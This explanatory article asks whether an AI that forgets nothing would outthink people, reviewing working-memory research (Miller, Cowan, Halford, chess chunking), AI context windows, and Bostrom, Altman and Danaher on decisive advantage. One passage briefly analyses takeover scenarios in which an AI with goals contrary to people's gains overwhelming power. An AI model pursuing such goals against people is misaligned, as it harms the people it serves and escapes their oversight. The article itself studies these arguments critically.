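# Would an AI That Forgets Nothing Outthink People? Memory, Working-Memory Limits and Superhuman AI

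## What is the argument that perfect memory would make AI superhuman?

People can keep only about four things in mind at once, and they forget most of what they learn. These limits are less obvious in computers. A common argument is that, because of this difference, an artificial intelligence (AI) with a large and lasting memory would think better than any human, perhaps so much better that people could neither compete with it nor check its work.

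Suppose a 500-page contract has two conflicting clauses. Page 40 lets either party leave on thirty days' notice, and page 410 binds the supplier to deliver for three years regardless. A lawyer reading from the start reaches page 410 many hours after page 40. By then she has forgotten the earlier wording and may remember only that notice came up, so she has to suspect a conflict and go back to check. If each page holds two clauses, the contract has 1,000 clauses and 499,500 pairs that might conflict. Some conflicts appear only when a third clause, such as a definition, is considered, and there are about 166 million possible triples, which nobody checks one by one. A machine that still has the text of page 40 available when it reaches page 410 does not need to remember it, so on the face of it, the machine should find the conflict more reliably than the lawyer.

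### Memory in people and in language models

Psychologists divide the memory the lawyer uses into two stores, working memory and long-term memory. Working memory is the small set of items a mind can hold and manipulate at once during a task. Its contents last some 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them, according to the review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, and it holds about four chunks, give or take one. A chunk is a group of elements that long-term memory has bound into a single unit. Someone who can read holds the word "contract" as one chunk, while someone who can't has to hold eight separate letters. The same effect explains why people can repeat many more words from a meaningful sentence than from a random list, a finding that *Towards theoretically understanding how long-term memory semantics can support working memory performance* attributes to stored knowledge.

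Long-term memory holds information that a person keeps for days to decades and must retrieve before using. *Delayed memory for complex visual stimuli does not benefit from distraction* describes its capacity as potentially unlimited, so size does not seem to be the problem. The usual complaint is about storing and retrieving information.

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems that stored knowledge does not answer, and crystallized intelligence is acquired knowledge and skill. An experienced lawyer uses crystallized intelligence when she checks notice periods and minimum terms first because she knows they often clash. She uses fluid intelligence when she works out what effect an unfamiliar kind of clause would have in a bankruptcy. Capacity is how much a system can hold and relate at once, as distinct from how much it knows.

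These machines are mostly large language models, programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text. They read and write in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. A model's context window is the text, measured in tokens, that it can use when producing its next token. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, numbers that normally stay fixed in use. AI Agents Guide's *Tokens and Context Windows* equates 200,000 tokens with roughly 150,000 words or 500 pages, the length of the contract. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says the company's flagship models can hold up to a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The contract would take up a fifth of that.

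Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page for developers, describes the context window as the model's "working memory". The comparison is natural but loose, because a long text that a model can look back over is at least as much like an open book as it is like the few ideas a person is holding in mind.

### Three ways to forget nothing

The phrase "forgets nothing" fits three quite different machines, and much of the argument's appeal comes from running them together.

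A machine may have the contract, along with every earlier contract and email, in its context window, where any of that text can affect the next word it writes. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described an extreme version in Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), a recorded talk to startup founders. His ideal was a very small reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context, which would hold every conversation, book and email of a person's lifetime. The model's weights would never change. Altman said that OpenAI could not build this yet. A trillion tokens is some 2.5 billion pages, a million times what fits in the context window of Anthropic's flagship models.

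A machine may instead store everything outside its context window and retrieve the records it needs. Anthropic describes a simple form of this, "written memory", in which Claude writes a note during one conversation and the software inserts it at the start of the next. Given the contract, such a machine might search for "termination" and read the dozen passages that come up. Even with complete records, it would find the conflict only if it searched for the right thing, which was also the lawyer's difficulty.

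Or a machine may learn everything permanently, with each experience changing the system itself, for instance by adjusting its weights. This is called continual learning, and it means that the system keeps learning from new experience after its original training without losing earlier abilities. A machine that had worked through ten thousand contracts in this way would know where problems usually occur without looking up any of them.

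A system can be good at one kind of memory and bad at another. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The test's ten parts come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval are scored separately. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken, scored four out of ten for working memory, losing points on sound and images but not on text. It scored four for retrieval, where it lost points for its tendency to make things up, and zero for storage.

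Hendrycks and colleagues regard a huge context window as a workaround for that missing storage. They argue that it is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that build on days or weeks of experience. Altman's ideal is the same workaround on the largest possible scale. So there is disagreement about which kind of perfect memory is worth having.

The choice also affects what kind of intelligence one could expect to gain. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) relates the parts of the AGI test to fluid and crystallized intelligence, and assigns both long-term storage and long-term retrieval to the crystallized side. If that is right, a machine that retrieves everything, or learns everything permanently, has mainly become more knowledgeable. We would need a further reason to think it has also become better at solving unfamiliar problems.

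### Bostrom on storage capacity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes storage capacity in a list of ten advantages that he expects digital minds to have over biological ones. The list appears in the third chapter, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints it.

Bostrom writes that human working memory can hold at most four or five chunks of information at once. He says it would be "misleading" to compare its size directly with the amount of RAM in a computer (the fast memory that holds the data a processor is working on), but he thinks it is clear that better hardware will allow digital minds to have larger working memories. He says this might enable them to "intuitively grasp complex relationships that humans can only fumblingly handle via plodding calculation".

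The warning about RAM matters because RAM is measured in bytes, and a chunk has no fixed size in bytes. A chunk can be a single digit or a chess opening. An ordinary laptop can hold thousands of copies of the contract in RAM without understanding any of them. Working memory is useful because a mind can relate the items to one another while it holds them, and a count of bytes doesn't measure that ability.

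The argument about intuitive grasp seems to be that a mind with a much larger working memory could see at once what people have to work out. A person sees at a glance that three dots form a triangle, but has to reason step by step about how twelve clauses bear on each other. Such a mind might take in the twelve clauses at a glance too. This would come close to what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of his chapter, explains this as the ability to carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, without necessarily being faster at the ones they can.

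The passage may not support so strong a conclusion. Bostrom grants that humans can handle these complex relationships, though clumsily, through slow calculation. If that calculation eventually gives the same answer, a larger working memory adds speed and perhaps reliability. It adds something more only if there are relationships that humans could never work out this way, or would work out too late to matter. Bostrom writes "might", which leaves open whether there are any.

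Bostrom claims less about long-term memory. People accumulate information so slowly that it is unclear whether they fill the available space in an ordinary lifetime. He cites one estimate that the adult brain stores about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, a couple of orders of magnitude less than a low-end smartphone. A machine could store vastly more and retrieve it vastly faster, but he does not claim in this passage that this would produce a new kind of understanding. The social consequences could still be large. He discusses memory sharing separately, imagining a billion copies of a program that synchronize their databases, so that each copy knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. The copies would need a common format for what they know, and he does not expect the first emulations of human brains to have one.

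### Altman's "infinite, perfect memory"

Eleven years later, the idea had become a product plan. In a Big Technology Podcast interview released on December 18, 2025 as *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win* (Kantrowitz, 2025), Altman said we have "no conception" of how good an AI's memory could get. He said that even the world's best personal assistant cannot remember every word you have ever said, or have read every email and document you have written. No human has "infinite, perfect memory", he said, but AI is "definitely gonna be able to do that". He compared the memory features of the time to GPT-2, OpenAI's crude text generator from 2019, and thought the full version might not come in 2026.

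Altman was describing a better assistant, one that would pick up small preferences its user had never thought to mention. In a follow-up article, *Seven Big Thoughts on OpenAI's Strategy & Future*, Kantrowitz concluded that people whose whole history is in ChatGPT will find it hard to leave. Neither argued that such a memory would make the system more intelligent.

*“Memory” emerges as a key focus in superintelligence debate*, a report in the trade publication MENA TECH, opens with the close link between human working memory and general intelligence. It then presents memory as a potential requirement for superintelligence, based mainly on Altman's remarks. But the research on working memory concerns the few items a person can hold and work with for several seconds, whereas Altman was talking about an archive of a person's life. Evidence about one does not apply to the other without further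 argument.

Later in the interview, Altman described a different gap. He said that present models, unlike toddlers, cannot notice that they are unable to do something, learn it, and get it right the next day. This is a wish for a machine that learns permanently, which is slightly at odds with his earlier ideal of a model whose weights never change.

### How strong the conclusion has to be

A machine could have a better memory than people without being a great threat or marvel. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012), a survey, includes the suggestion that extra parallel computing power could act as "something like a greater working memory". In a February 2013 post about the survey for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the legal philosopher John Danaher worked out what the bigger claims about AI require beyond better memory.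 He called the claim that future AIs will have decisive advantages over human beings the "Decisive Advantage Thesis", and he showed that two well-known arguments depend on it.

One argument, from the mathematician I. J. Good, is that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an intelligence explosion by building a better machine, which would build a better one again. Danaher points out that a modest edge over people would not be enough. If human-level design ability were sufficient, the explosion would already have happened. The machine has to be decisively better than people on all the mental dimensions that designing intelligent machines requires.

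The other argument is that catastrophe is likely if an AI has goals that contradict ours and is vastly more powerful than we are. The argument is not convincing without the vast power, because an unfriendly machine with ordinary human power would worry us about as much as an unfriendly human does. In both arguments, "decisive" means an advantage in ability so large that people could not compete with the system that has it, or could not check it.

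Memory plays a small part in Danaher's survey. He says that AIs would have greater memory capacity and more faithful recall, which could help with "some operations". He thought the full list of advantages, including speed, self-modification, copying and near-perfect cooperation, made a reasonably powerful case but not yet a sufficient one. Its defenders would still have to show that these advantages are the right kind to produce an intelligence explosion or a catastrophe.

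The more recent *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets a lower bar. It suggests that strong superiority on only "one or two dimensions" may be enough for a decisive advantage, citing groups such as the Spanish conquistadors, who turned relatively small leads in science, technology and planning into dominance over others. If this is correct, memory might suffice by itself. But the conquistadors are a weak precedent for that conclusion, because their lead lay in what their society had accumulated, and the supplement itself notes that the brains on the two sides did not differ much. The example suggests that a small lead in technology can turn into a large lead in power, but it doesn't show whether a lead in one mental faculty would produce that technology.

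### The four premises

Bostrom, Sotala and Danaher each treat memory as one item on a longer list. An argument that memory alone would give AI a decisive advantage would have to run roughly as follows.

1. Small working memory and forgetting hold human thinking back.
2. Engineers can build machines without these limits.
3. Lifting the limits yields more intelligence, and not merely more storage.
4. People cannot get the same gain from tools.

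The first premise is a causal claim, but some other factor might explain why people with larger working memories reason better, and forgetting might help reasoning by clearing away what no longer matters. Whether the second premise is true depends on which sense of "forgetting nothing" is meant, although it looks like the safest of the four given context windows of a million tokens. It also requires that the machine can use what it holds, because fitting a contract in the window is of little help if the model overlooks page 40.

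The argument depends mostly on the third premise. In the contract example, an AI could lay the two clauses side by side and still not see what they jointly imply. Bostrom's remark about intuitive grasp is a reason to believe the premise, but he presents it as a possibility and gives no evidence for it in the passage.

The fourth premise concerns whom the AI is compared with. The lawyer in the opening example worked unaided, but real lawyers have search functions, tables of clauses, junior colleagues and, by now, language models. The physicist David Deutsch holds that people and machines can differ only in speed and memory, both of which people can supplement. In the December interview, Altman proposed a demanding definition of superintelligence as a system that could run a country, a large company or a major laboratory better than any person could, "even with the assistance of AI".

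If all four premises hold, a machine that forgets nothing will out-think people, whatever tools they use. Its advantage is decisive if the gain in the third premise is also large, but the premises do not guarantee that. If the third premise fails, the machine is an excellent archive that makes its users better informed. If only the fourth fails, the machine beats an unaided person, but people with good tools can reach the same results, possibly later and at greater expense. If engineers can remove the limits in only one of the three ways, the advantage covers only the tasks that depend on that one. For example, a machine with everything in view would be very good at checking long contracts but might learn nothing from checking them.

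## How much can a person hold in mind at once?

The usual estimate for working memory today is about four chunks, lower than the seven most people have heard. The figure of seven comes from a lecture that the Harvard psychologist George Miller gave in 1955 and published the next year. People can repeat roughly seven digits when they are free to rehearse and group them, but only about four when an experimenter prevents both.

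### Miller's seven

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, compared two kinds of experiment that both gave answers near seven. In one kind, a listener hears a single tone and identifies it from a known set. Listeners never confused the tones when the set had two or three, but often did when it had five or more. Miller scored the results in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives. For pitch, listeners managed at most about 2.5 bits, enough to tell six tones apart, however many tones the experimenter used. The average over loudness, saltiness, the length of a line and other simple qualities was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories.

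The other kind of experiment tested memory span, the longest list a person can repeat straight after hearing it. Memory span turned out to depend mainly on the number of items and rather little on how much information each one carries, though Miller had expected bits to set this limit too. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits, so a person who can repeat seven digits is holding 23 bits. If bits set the limit, the same person could repeat 23 binary digits, which carry one bit each, but only two or three words drawn at random from a list of a thousand, which carry about 10 bits each. People actually repeated about nine binary digits and about five words. Miller called these items chunks. He suspected that the appearance of seven in both kinds of experiment was only "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

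If the limit is on chunks, people can remember more by putting more into each chunk. Miller's example was Sidney Smith, a psychologist who drilled himself in renaming groups of binary digits. In one scheme he replaced each group of three with a number from 0 to 7, so that 101000100 became 504. He could repeat 12 of these numbers, which stand for 36 binary digits. With groups of four or five, he could repeat about 40 binary digits without error. Volunteers who had studied a scheme for only five or ten minutes also improved, but by less than expected from the number of digits in each group. Miller thought the translation had to be almost automatic, because otherwise a person would lose part of the next group while still working on the last one.

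### Cowan's four

People who hear a list of digits usually repeat it silently and look for patterns in it, and both habits help them recall more digits. Nelson Cowan collected experiments that make these habits difficult or impossible, and argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) that without them people can hold an average of three to five chunks in mind. He defined a chunk as a group of items that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use, so "fbicbsibmirs" is four chunks to someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS.

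In one of Cowan's experiments, people played a rhyming game on a computer while ignoring lists of digits in their headphones. Occasionally the game stopped, and they had to type the list they had just ignored. Adults put about 3.5 digits in the right places, whether the list was short or long. When they had been listening to the list, they got 5.4. First graders got 2.3 when ignoring the list and 3.5 when listening. Cowan gave most weight to the constant result across list lengths, because a store with a fixed number of places would produce it. George Sperling had found something similar in 1960, when he flashed letters on a screen for a twentieth of a second. People could report about four, however many there were.

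Four is an average, and adults in the headphone experiment ranged from about two digits to almost six. People with larger working memories also tend to do better on intelligence tests, though researchers dispute why. Cowan's shorter paper *The Magical Mystery Four* again gives a limit of three to five meaningful items for young adults. Other psychologists doubted that a single limit explains all these results. *The magical number 4 in vision* (2001), a commentary on his longer article, argued that the limits on visual processing are distinct from those in other kinds of memory. Cowan accepts that the limit of four appears only under carefully controlled conditions. In everyday tasks people rehearse, group items and draw on what they know, so it is hard to say how many separate things they have in mind.

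### Measuring capacity with colored squares

Another problem with testing memory by having people recite a list is that saying the first items aloud may disturb their memory of the rest. In 1997, Steven Luck and Edward Vogel avoided this problem with a task now called change detection, which requires only one answer per trial.

1. The participant sees an array of one to twelve small colored squares for a tenth of a second.
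2. The screen stays blank for nine tenths of a second.
3. The squares come back, either exactly as before or with one of them in a new color.
4. The participant says whether anything changed.

People were nearly perfect with up to three squares, slightly worse with four, and much worse with more. Luck and Vogel also tried bars that could differ in size, orientation, color and whether they had a gap in the middle. People kept track of all four features as easily as one, so they could remember sixteen features across four bars. Luck and Vogel concluded that visual working memory holds whole objects. That may overstate how much it can hold, because when Kyle Hardman and Cowan repeated the test in 2015, people did worse when they had to remember more features of each object.

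Cowan worked out a way to turn the answers into a number of items. It applies to a version in which the experimenter marks one square in the second array and asks whether that particular square has changed. Let N be the number of squares and K the number the participant has in memory. The marked square is one of the remembered ones with probability K/N, and then the participant answers correctly. Otherwise the participant guesses, and says "changed" with some probability g. The hit rate H is the share of changed trials on which the participant reports a change. The false-alarm rate FA is the share of unchanged trials on which the participant wrongly reports one. So:

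H = K/N + (1 − K/N) × g

FA = (1 − K/N) × g

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the guessing and leaves H − FA = K/N, or

**K = N × (H − FA)**

Suppose a participant sees six squares, catches 75% of the changes and reports a change on 15% of the trials that had none. Then K = 6 × (0.75 − 0.15) = 3.6. She holds 3.6 of the six squares in mind, so she remembers the marked square on 60% of trials. On the other 40% she guesses "changed" a little over a third of the time, which produces the 15% false-alarm rate.

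The formula has to fit the task. If the whole array comes back with no square marked, a participant who sees that her remembered squares are unchanged must still guess whether any of the others changed. For that version, *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* divides the result by 1 − FA, so the same 75% and 15% would give 4.2 items. The number of squares also matters, since K can't be larger than N. *The voluntary utilization of visual working memory* averages people's scores on arrays of four and eight squares. A person who could hold six squares would score at most four on the smaller array, so the average would understate her capacity.

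Luck and Vogel's participants could hold between 2.2 and 4.7 items in mind. Luck told Cowan that a graduate student who spent months on such tasks reached about six.

### Slots or a shared resource

Cowan's formula treats a square as either remembered or not. This matches the theory that working memory has three or four slots, each of which stores one object accurately, and that objects without a slot are lost completely. Change detection is a weak test of that theory, because a person with only a rough memory of a red square will still notice if it turns green.

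Later experiments measured how precisely people remember each item. In a delayed-estimation task, participants see several colored squares, then pick the exact color of one of them from a color wheel. *Changing concepts of working memory* (Ma, Husain and Bays, 2014) reviews a series of such studies and reports that errors grow gradually as items are added, with no sudden step at four. The same happens with orientation and direction of motion. If memory had four slots, the typical error would be the same for one to four items and only then grow. People can also decide how to divide their memory. When the experimenter signals that one item is more likely to be tested, they remember it more precisely and the others less precisely.

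Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that working memory is a limited resource that people can divide among any number of items. The smaller an item's share, the noisier the memory of it. On this view, someone looking at eight squares might remember all eight, but imprecisely. Defenders of the slot theory have proposed a compromise in which several slots can hold the same object. People would then remember a single square very precisely and start to guess only when there are more squares than slots. In another version of the resource theory, precision varies randomly between items and between trials.

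The dispute is hard to settle because the compromise theories predict such similar errors. A laboratory at the University of New South Wales finds that its change-detection data, including response times, favor all-or-nothing storage. Neither side thinks the capacity is large. But if the resource theory is right, "four things" summarizes how quickly quality falls as items are added, and a mind with more of the resource would remember three items more precisely and also remember more items roughly.

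### Why there is a limit

According to the review *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, all the main theories accept that capacity is limited, that attention is central and that people quickly forget what they stop attending to. Theorists agree less about why capacity is limited, and the three main explanations are decay, a limited resource and interference.

Decay means that a memory fades within seconds unless the person refreshes it, and a person can refresh only so many items before the first is gone. The British psychologist Alan Baddeley estimated that silent rehearsal can maintain about two seconds of speech, which would explain why people remember fewer long words than short ones. Pierre Barrouillet and colleagues found that memory for a list of letters suffers most when a second task leaves few free moments for refreshing. But Cowan calls the question of whether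 time itself causes forgetting nearly intractable, because anything that happens during a delay may interfere with the memory. Decay also doesn't easily explain the results with colored squares. The delay is the same for three squares as for eight, so the theory has to add that people can't refresh eight squares in under a second.

The resource explanation fits the gradual loss of precision and the trade-off between favored and neglected items. But Ma and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the resource's physical nature in the brain had yet to be established.

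Interference is the loss of accuracy when other stored items compete with the one a person is trying to recall. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people lists of words and tested them on one randomly chosen word. They made more errors on longer lists, and nearly all the errors were other words from the same list. His analysis showed that longer lists damaged what he calls bindings, the temporary links between each word and its place, but left memory for the words themselves intact. A lawyer with the same trouble would remember that a contract mentions both thirty days and three years but forget which party each period applies to.

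None of these explanations accounts for all the data alone, and which of them are right matters for the comparison with machines. If human memories fade or draw on a limited resource in the brain, a computer with ample, lasting storage has neither problem. If memories interfere with each other, more storage might not help, because each added item can interfere with the others. A machine with a full context window might have the same difficulty.

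### How many variables people can relate

Remembering four squares is easier than working out how four things affect one another. Graeme Halford, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, argued that the ability to relate things is the better measure of capacity. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) rate the difficulty of a thought by the number of variables a person must relate in a single step. "The cat is bigger than the mouse" relates two things. A sum relates three, the two numbers and their total. A proportion, such as 2 is to 3 as 6 is to 9, relates four, which they give as the usual human limit.

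Halford and three colleagues tested this in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) by asking people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. If a drug lowers fever more in adults than in children, drug and age interact. If that difference is larger in females than in males, there is a three-way interaction, and if that in turn depends on the time of day, there is a four-way one. Participants had to match statements of this kind to the graphs. The task suits the purpose because the effect of each variable depends on all the others, so nobody can solve it by taking two variables at a time. *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005), a blog post that quotes a report of the study, describes the participants as academics who were used to interpreting such data.

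Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions. Participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Their confidence also fell, according to the University of Queensland (2005). Halford's team concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can handle.

This is probably the closest that psychological research comes to Bostrom's "complex relationships that humans can only fumblingly handle". Participants failed even though the graphs displayed the data and they did not have to memorize it. Their difficulty seems to have been in relating the variables to one another, which writing things down doesn't automatically solve. But they may also have failed because the harder graphs contained far more data. If every variable has two values, a three-way interaction has eight conditions to compare and a five-way interaction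 has 32, and the work of comparing items with one another grows faster than the number of items.

People may still be able to understand a five-way interaction, because they normally break such problems up, and the experimenters chose a task that was hard to break up. A statistician might hold the time of day fixed, work out the remaining pattern, and then repeat this for another time. Halford, Wilson and Phillips call this segmentation. People can also combine several variables into one, as when they think of speed instead of distance and time. This leaves them less to hold in mind, but they have to separate speed into distance and time again to see what happens when the journey takes longer.

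Both methods take time and require the person to notice that they are needed. Halford suggested that a worker facing too many variables may simplify the task and so make the wrong decision, especially under time pressure or when circumstances combine in an unusual way. He was extrapolating from the experiment, but the suggestion is plausible.

### What experts do with four chunks

Chess masters seem to exceed these limits, but only with positions from real games. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon, at Carnegie Mellon University, showed chess positions to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds each and asked them to set up the pieces from memory. When the positions came from the middle of real games, the master placed about sixteen pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage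 disappeared.

So the master's advantage came from recognizing familiar groups, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembering each as a unit, rather than from a better memory in general. Chase and Simon could identify the groups from the timing, because players put down several related pieces in quick succession and then paused for two seconds or more before the next group. Fernand Gobet and Simon later found that masters do have a slight advantage even on random boards, presumably because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. According to Cowan, their work also indicated that experts remember larger chunks than weaker players, but not more of them. The number of chunks may be even smaller than four. In experiments that Gobet and Gary Clarkson published in 2004, players recalled only about two chunks in more than half of the conditions.

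The best-known case of deliberate training is a student, S.F., whom Ericsson, Chase and Faloon described in 1980. He began with an ordinary span of seven digits. He practiced for about an hour a day, several days a week, and after more than 230 hours he could repeat 79 digits heard once, at one per second. S.F. was a keen long-distance runner, and he had started to hear the digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When a group made no sense as a time, he often treated it as an age or a date.

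His working memory had not grown tenfold. His span dropped back to about six when the experimenters switched from digits to letters, and it also fell when they gave him digits he could not read as running times. He rarely put more than four digits in a group. As the lists got longer, he combined about three or four groups at a time into larger ones, so each level stayed within the normal human limit.

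Even so, 79 digits make about twenty groups, too many for S.F. to have held in mind at once. In 1995, Ericsson and Walter Kintsch explained such feats with a theory of long-term working memory. They argued that experts can store new information in long-term memory within seconds and keep only a few cues to it in working memory. Each cue leads quickly to a set of stored details. At the end of a session, S.F. could still recall most of the digits he had heard, so they could not have been only in a store that empties in seconds. Similarly, readers who are interrupted halfway through a story can usually resume it with little loss, although the interruption must have cleared the last few sentences from working memory.

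Cowan gives an everyday example of a shopper who has forgotten part of a short list. She remembers that it had three fruits and that she already has apples and bananas, which is enough for her to recall the third. Her knowledge of what usually goes on such lists partly makes up for her limited working memory.

An experienced lawyer has the same kind of help, because she can hold "supplier's minimum term" as one chunk, along with its usual consequences, while a student has to hold the wording piece by piece. A chunk can be as large as the person's knowledge allows, so comparing four chunks with a million tokens is as misleading as comparing them with bytes of RAM.

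Chunking also has drawbacks. S.F.'s skill was useless for letters, and the chess master's was nearly useless for random boards, so chunking helps people least when a problem is really new. A chunk can also hide details. Miller observed that eyewitnesses tend to remember their own verbal description of an event, and that their mistakes follow from the description they chose. A lawyer who remembers page 40 as a "standard notice clause" may forget its one unusual phrase. A machine with access to the exact wording at least has a chance to catch it.

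The limit of four also affects how people build chunks. Cowan thinks that chunks can gradually grow without end, because an existing chunk takes up only one place however large it is. But to join separate items into a new chunk, a person has to hold all of them in mind together, so each step can combine only about four. If he is right, a small working memory doesn't limit how complex a person's ideas can become, but it does make them slower to build. A mind that could join forty items in one step might learn an unfamiliar subject much faster than people do.

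## Does a larger working memory make a person more intelligent?

People with larger working memories tend to do better on tests of fluid intelligence, and this is one of the closest links between mental abilities. It is less certain that the larger memory causes the better reasoning. Training programs have raised scores on memory tasks without raising intelligence, but they may not have enlarged working memory much either.

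### How close the link is

Kyllonen and Christal (1990), in *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?*, tested 2,144 US Air Force recruits in four groups. Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning* (2014) describes one of their tasks. Recruits briefly saw three letters on a computer, such as H, N and C, and then had to move each one four places forward in the alphabet, giving L, R and G. Moving one letter is easy, but they had to remember each result while working out the next.

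Among the recruits, working memory and reasoning correlated at .80 to .90, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the shared variance, which is how much of the variation among people on one measure the other can predict. Here it was 64% to 81%, hence the paper's title. The two abilities were still distinguishable, because reasoning correlated more strongly with general knowledge and working memory with speed.

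Some of the similarity may have come from the choice of tests. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) points out that the recruits did arithmetic problems in the reasoning tests and mental arithmetic in the memory tests, so anyone good at arithmetic would have done well on both.

Ackerman, Beier and Boyle (2005), in *Working Memory and Intelligence*, combined 86 samples and found an average correlation of .48 between working memory and intelligence. Two groups replied that this was far too low. Michael Kane, David Hambrick and Andrew Conway estimated the correlation at .72, and Klaus Oberauer and colleagues at .85.

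| Analysis | What it compares | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyllonen and Christal | Factors, in four groups of recruits | .80 to .90 | 64% to 81% |
| Ackerman and colleagues | Pairs of tests, in 86 samples | .48 | 23% |
| Kane, Hambrick and Conway | Factors, in 14 data sets | .72 | 52% |
| Oberauer and colleagues | Factors, from Ackerman's data | .85 | 72% |

The estimates differ mainly because Ackerman and colleagues averaged correlations between individual tests, while the others correlated factors. A factor is a statistical estimate of what several tests have in common. Any one test also measures some skill of its own, such as reading or mental arithmetic, which lowers its correlation with other tests. If working memory and fluid intelligence correlate at .85, and each test correlates at .7 with the ability it is meant to measure, two single tests will correlate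 at only .7 × .85 × .7, or about .42. Ackerman and colleagues had corrected for random error in the scores, but that correction doesn't remove the effect of skills specific to each test. Kane's group also kept only studies of fluid intelligence, whereas the original analysis used a broader measure of general intelligence.

The higher figures are probably the better guide to whether the two abilities go together, but they are not very stable. The correlation ranged from .41 to 1.00 across the 14 data sets that Kane's group used. Even a correlation of .85 leaves more than a quarter of the differences in intelligence unexplained.

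How closely working memory tracks reasoning also depends on the test's time limit. Adam Chuderski gave tests of working memory and reasoning to 1,377 people. According to Scientific American, working memory accounted for all the differences in reasoning when people had 20 minutes, but only 38% when they had an hour. With more time, other abilities also mattered, including how well people learned from earlier problems in the test. This fits Bostrom's remark that people can handle complex relationships through slow calculation. Someone who can hold less in mind may reach the same answer by drawing a diagram or starting again, if there is time.

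### Storage or control of attention

Tests that only require storage predict intelligence less well than tests that add a second task. In *Working Memory and Fluid Intelligence*, Conway, Getz and colleagues describe an early example from 1980, in which Meredyth Daneman and Patricia Carpenter had people read sentences aloud and remember the last word of each. Scores on this task correlated at .59 with the verbal part of the SAT, a college admission test, while scores for remembering a plain list of words correlated at .35. Later researchers got similar results when they replaced the reading with sums, so the sentences themselves did not explain the difference. Conway and colleagues also mention patients who could repeat only two digits yet managed a wide range of complex tasks fairly normally.

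Randall Engle, a psychologist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, takes such results to mean that working-memory tests measure control of attention more than storage. He and three colleagues reported in *Working memory, short-term memory, and general fluid intelligence* (1999) that working memory was strongly connected to fluid intelligence, whereas simple short-term storage was not. He thinks tests of working memory and fluid intelligence both require a person to keep a goal in mind and resist distraction. Lee and Engle (2026) add in *Beyond Working Memory Capacity* that memory tests depend more on retaining information, while reasoning tests depend more on discarding ideas that have failed.

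In some experiments, people listen to one voice and ignore another. People with small working memories are more likely to notice their own name in the voice they should be ignoring. But when told to monitor both voices, people with large working memories notice their name more often. They seem to be better at directing attention where the task requires it, which a larger store alone would not explain.

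But attention control has been hard to measure. Researchers often time people on an easy task and on a version with a distraction, such as naming the ink color of the word "green" printed in red, and subtract the first time from the second. Rey-Mermet, Gade and colleagues (2019) explain in *Is executive control related to working memory capacity and fluid intelligence?* that this subtraction can make general slowness look like poor control. For example, if a fast person takes 400 milliseconds on the easy task and 600 with the distraction, and a slow person takes 600 and 900, both take 50% longer with the distraction, but the difference is 200 milliseconds for the fast person and 300 for the slow one.

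So they gave each participant an individual deadline and measured accuracy instead. The measures of control then had too little in common to form a factor, and none of them was related to working memory or fluid intelligence. If that result held generally, Engle's explanation would be seriously weakened. However, *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* (2026) reports newer attention tests that are reliable, form a factor and correlate with both working memory and fluid intelligence, though they also overlap with processing speed more than earlier work had suggested.

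A rival explanation, which fits Halford's work on relating variables, is that people reason better when they can keep track of more relations. *Which working memory functions predict intelligence* (2008) takes this view and describes working memory as a system for building temporary links between items. The two explanations may be compatible. Li and Birney (2026), in *Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence Together*, varied both demands in one task and concluded that neither is crucial alone.

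On either explanation, the correlation is poor evidence that more storage makes people more intelligent. The lawyer who misses a conflict between two clauses may have kept both in mind but been thinking about a third, or failed to connect them. A machine that can hold more clauses would have the same problem unless its builders also improved how it selects and relates them.

### What happens when people train their working memory

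If a larger working memory makes people more intelligent, enlarging it should raise their intelligence scores. In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported this effect. Their participants practiced a task called dual n-back for about 25 minutes a day. They watched squares appear in different positions while listening to a series of letters, and had to respond whenever a position or letter matched the one n steps earlier. The program increased n as they improved. After 8 to 19 days, they did better than untrained people on matrix problems, in which a person finds the missing piece of a pattern. People who trained for more days gained more.

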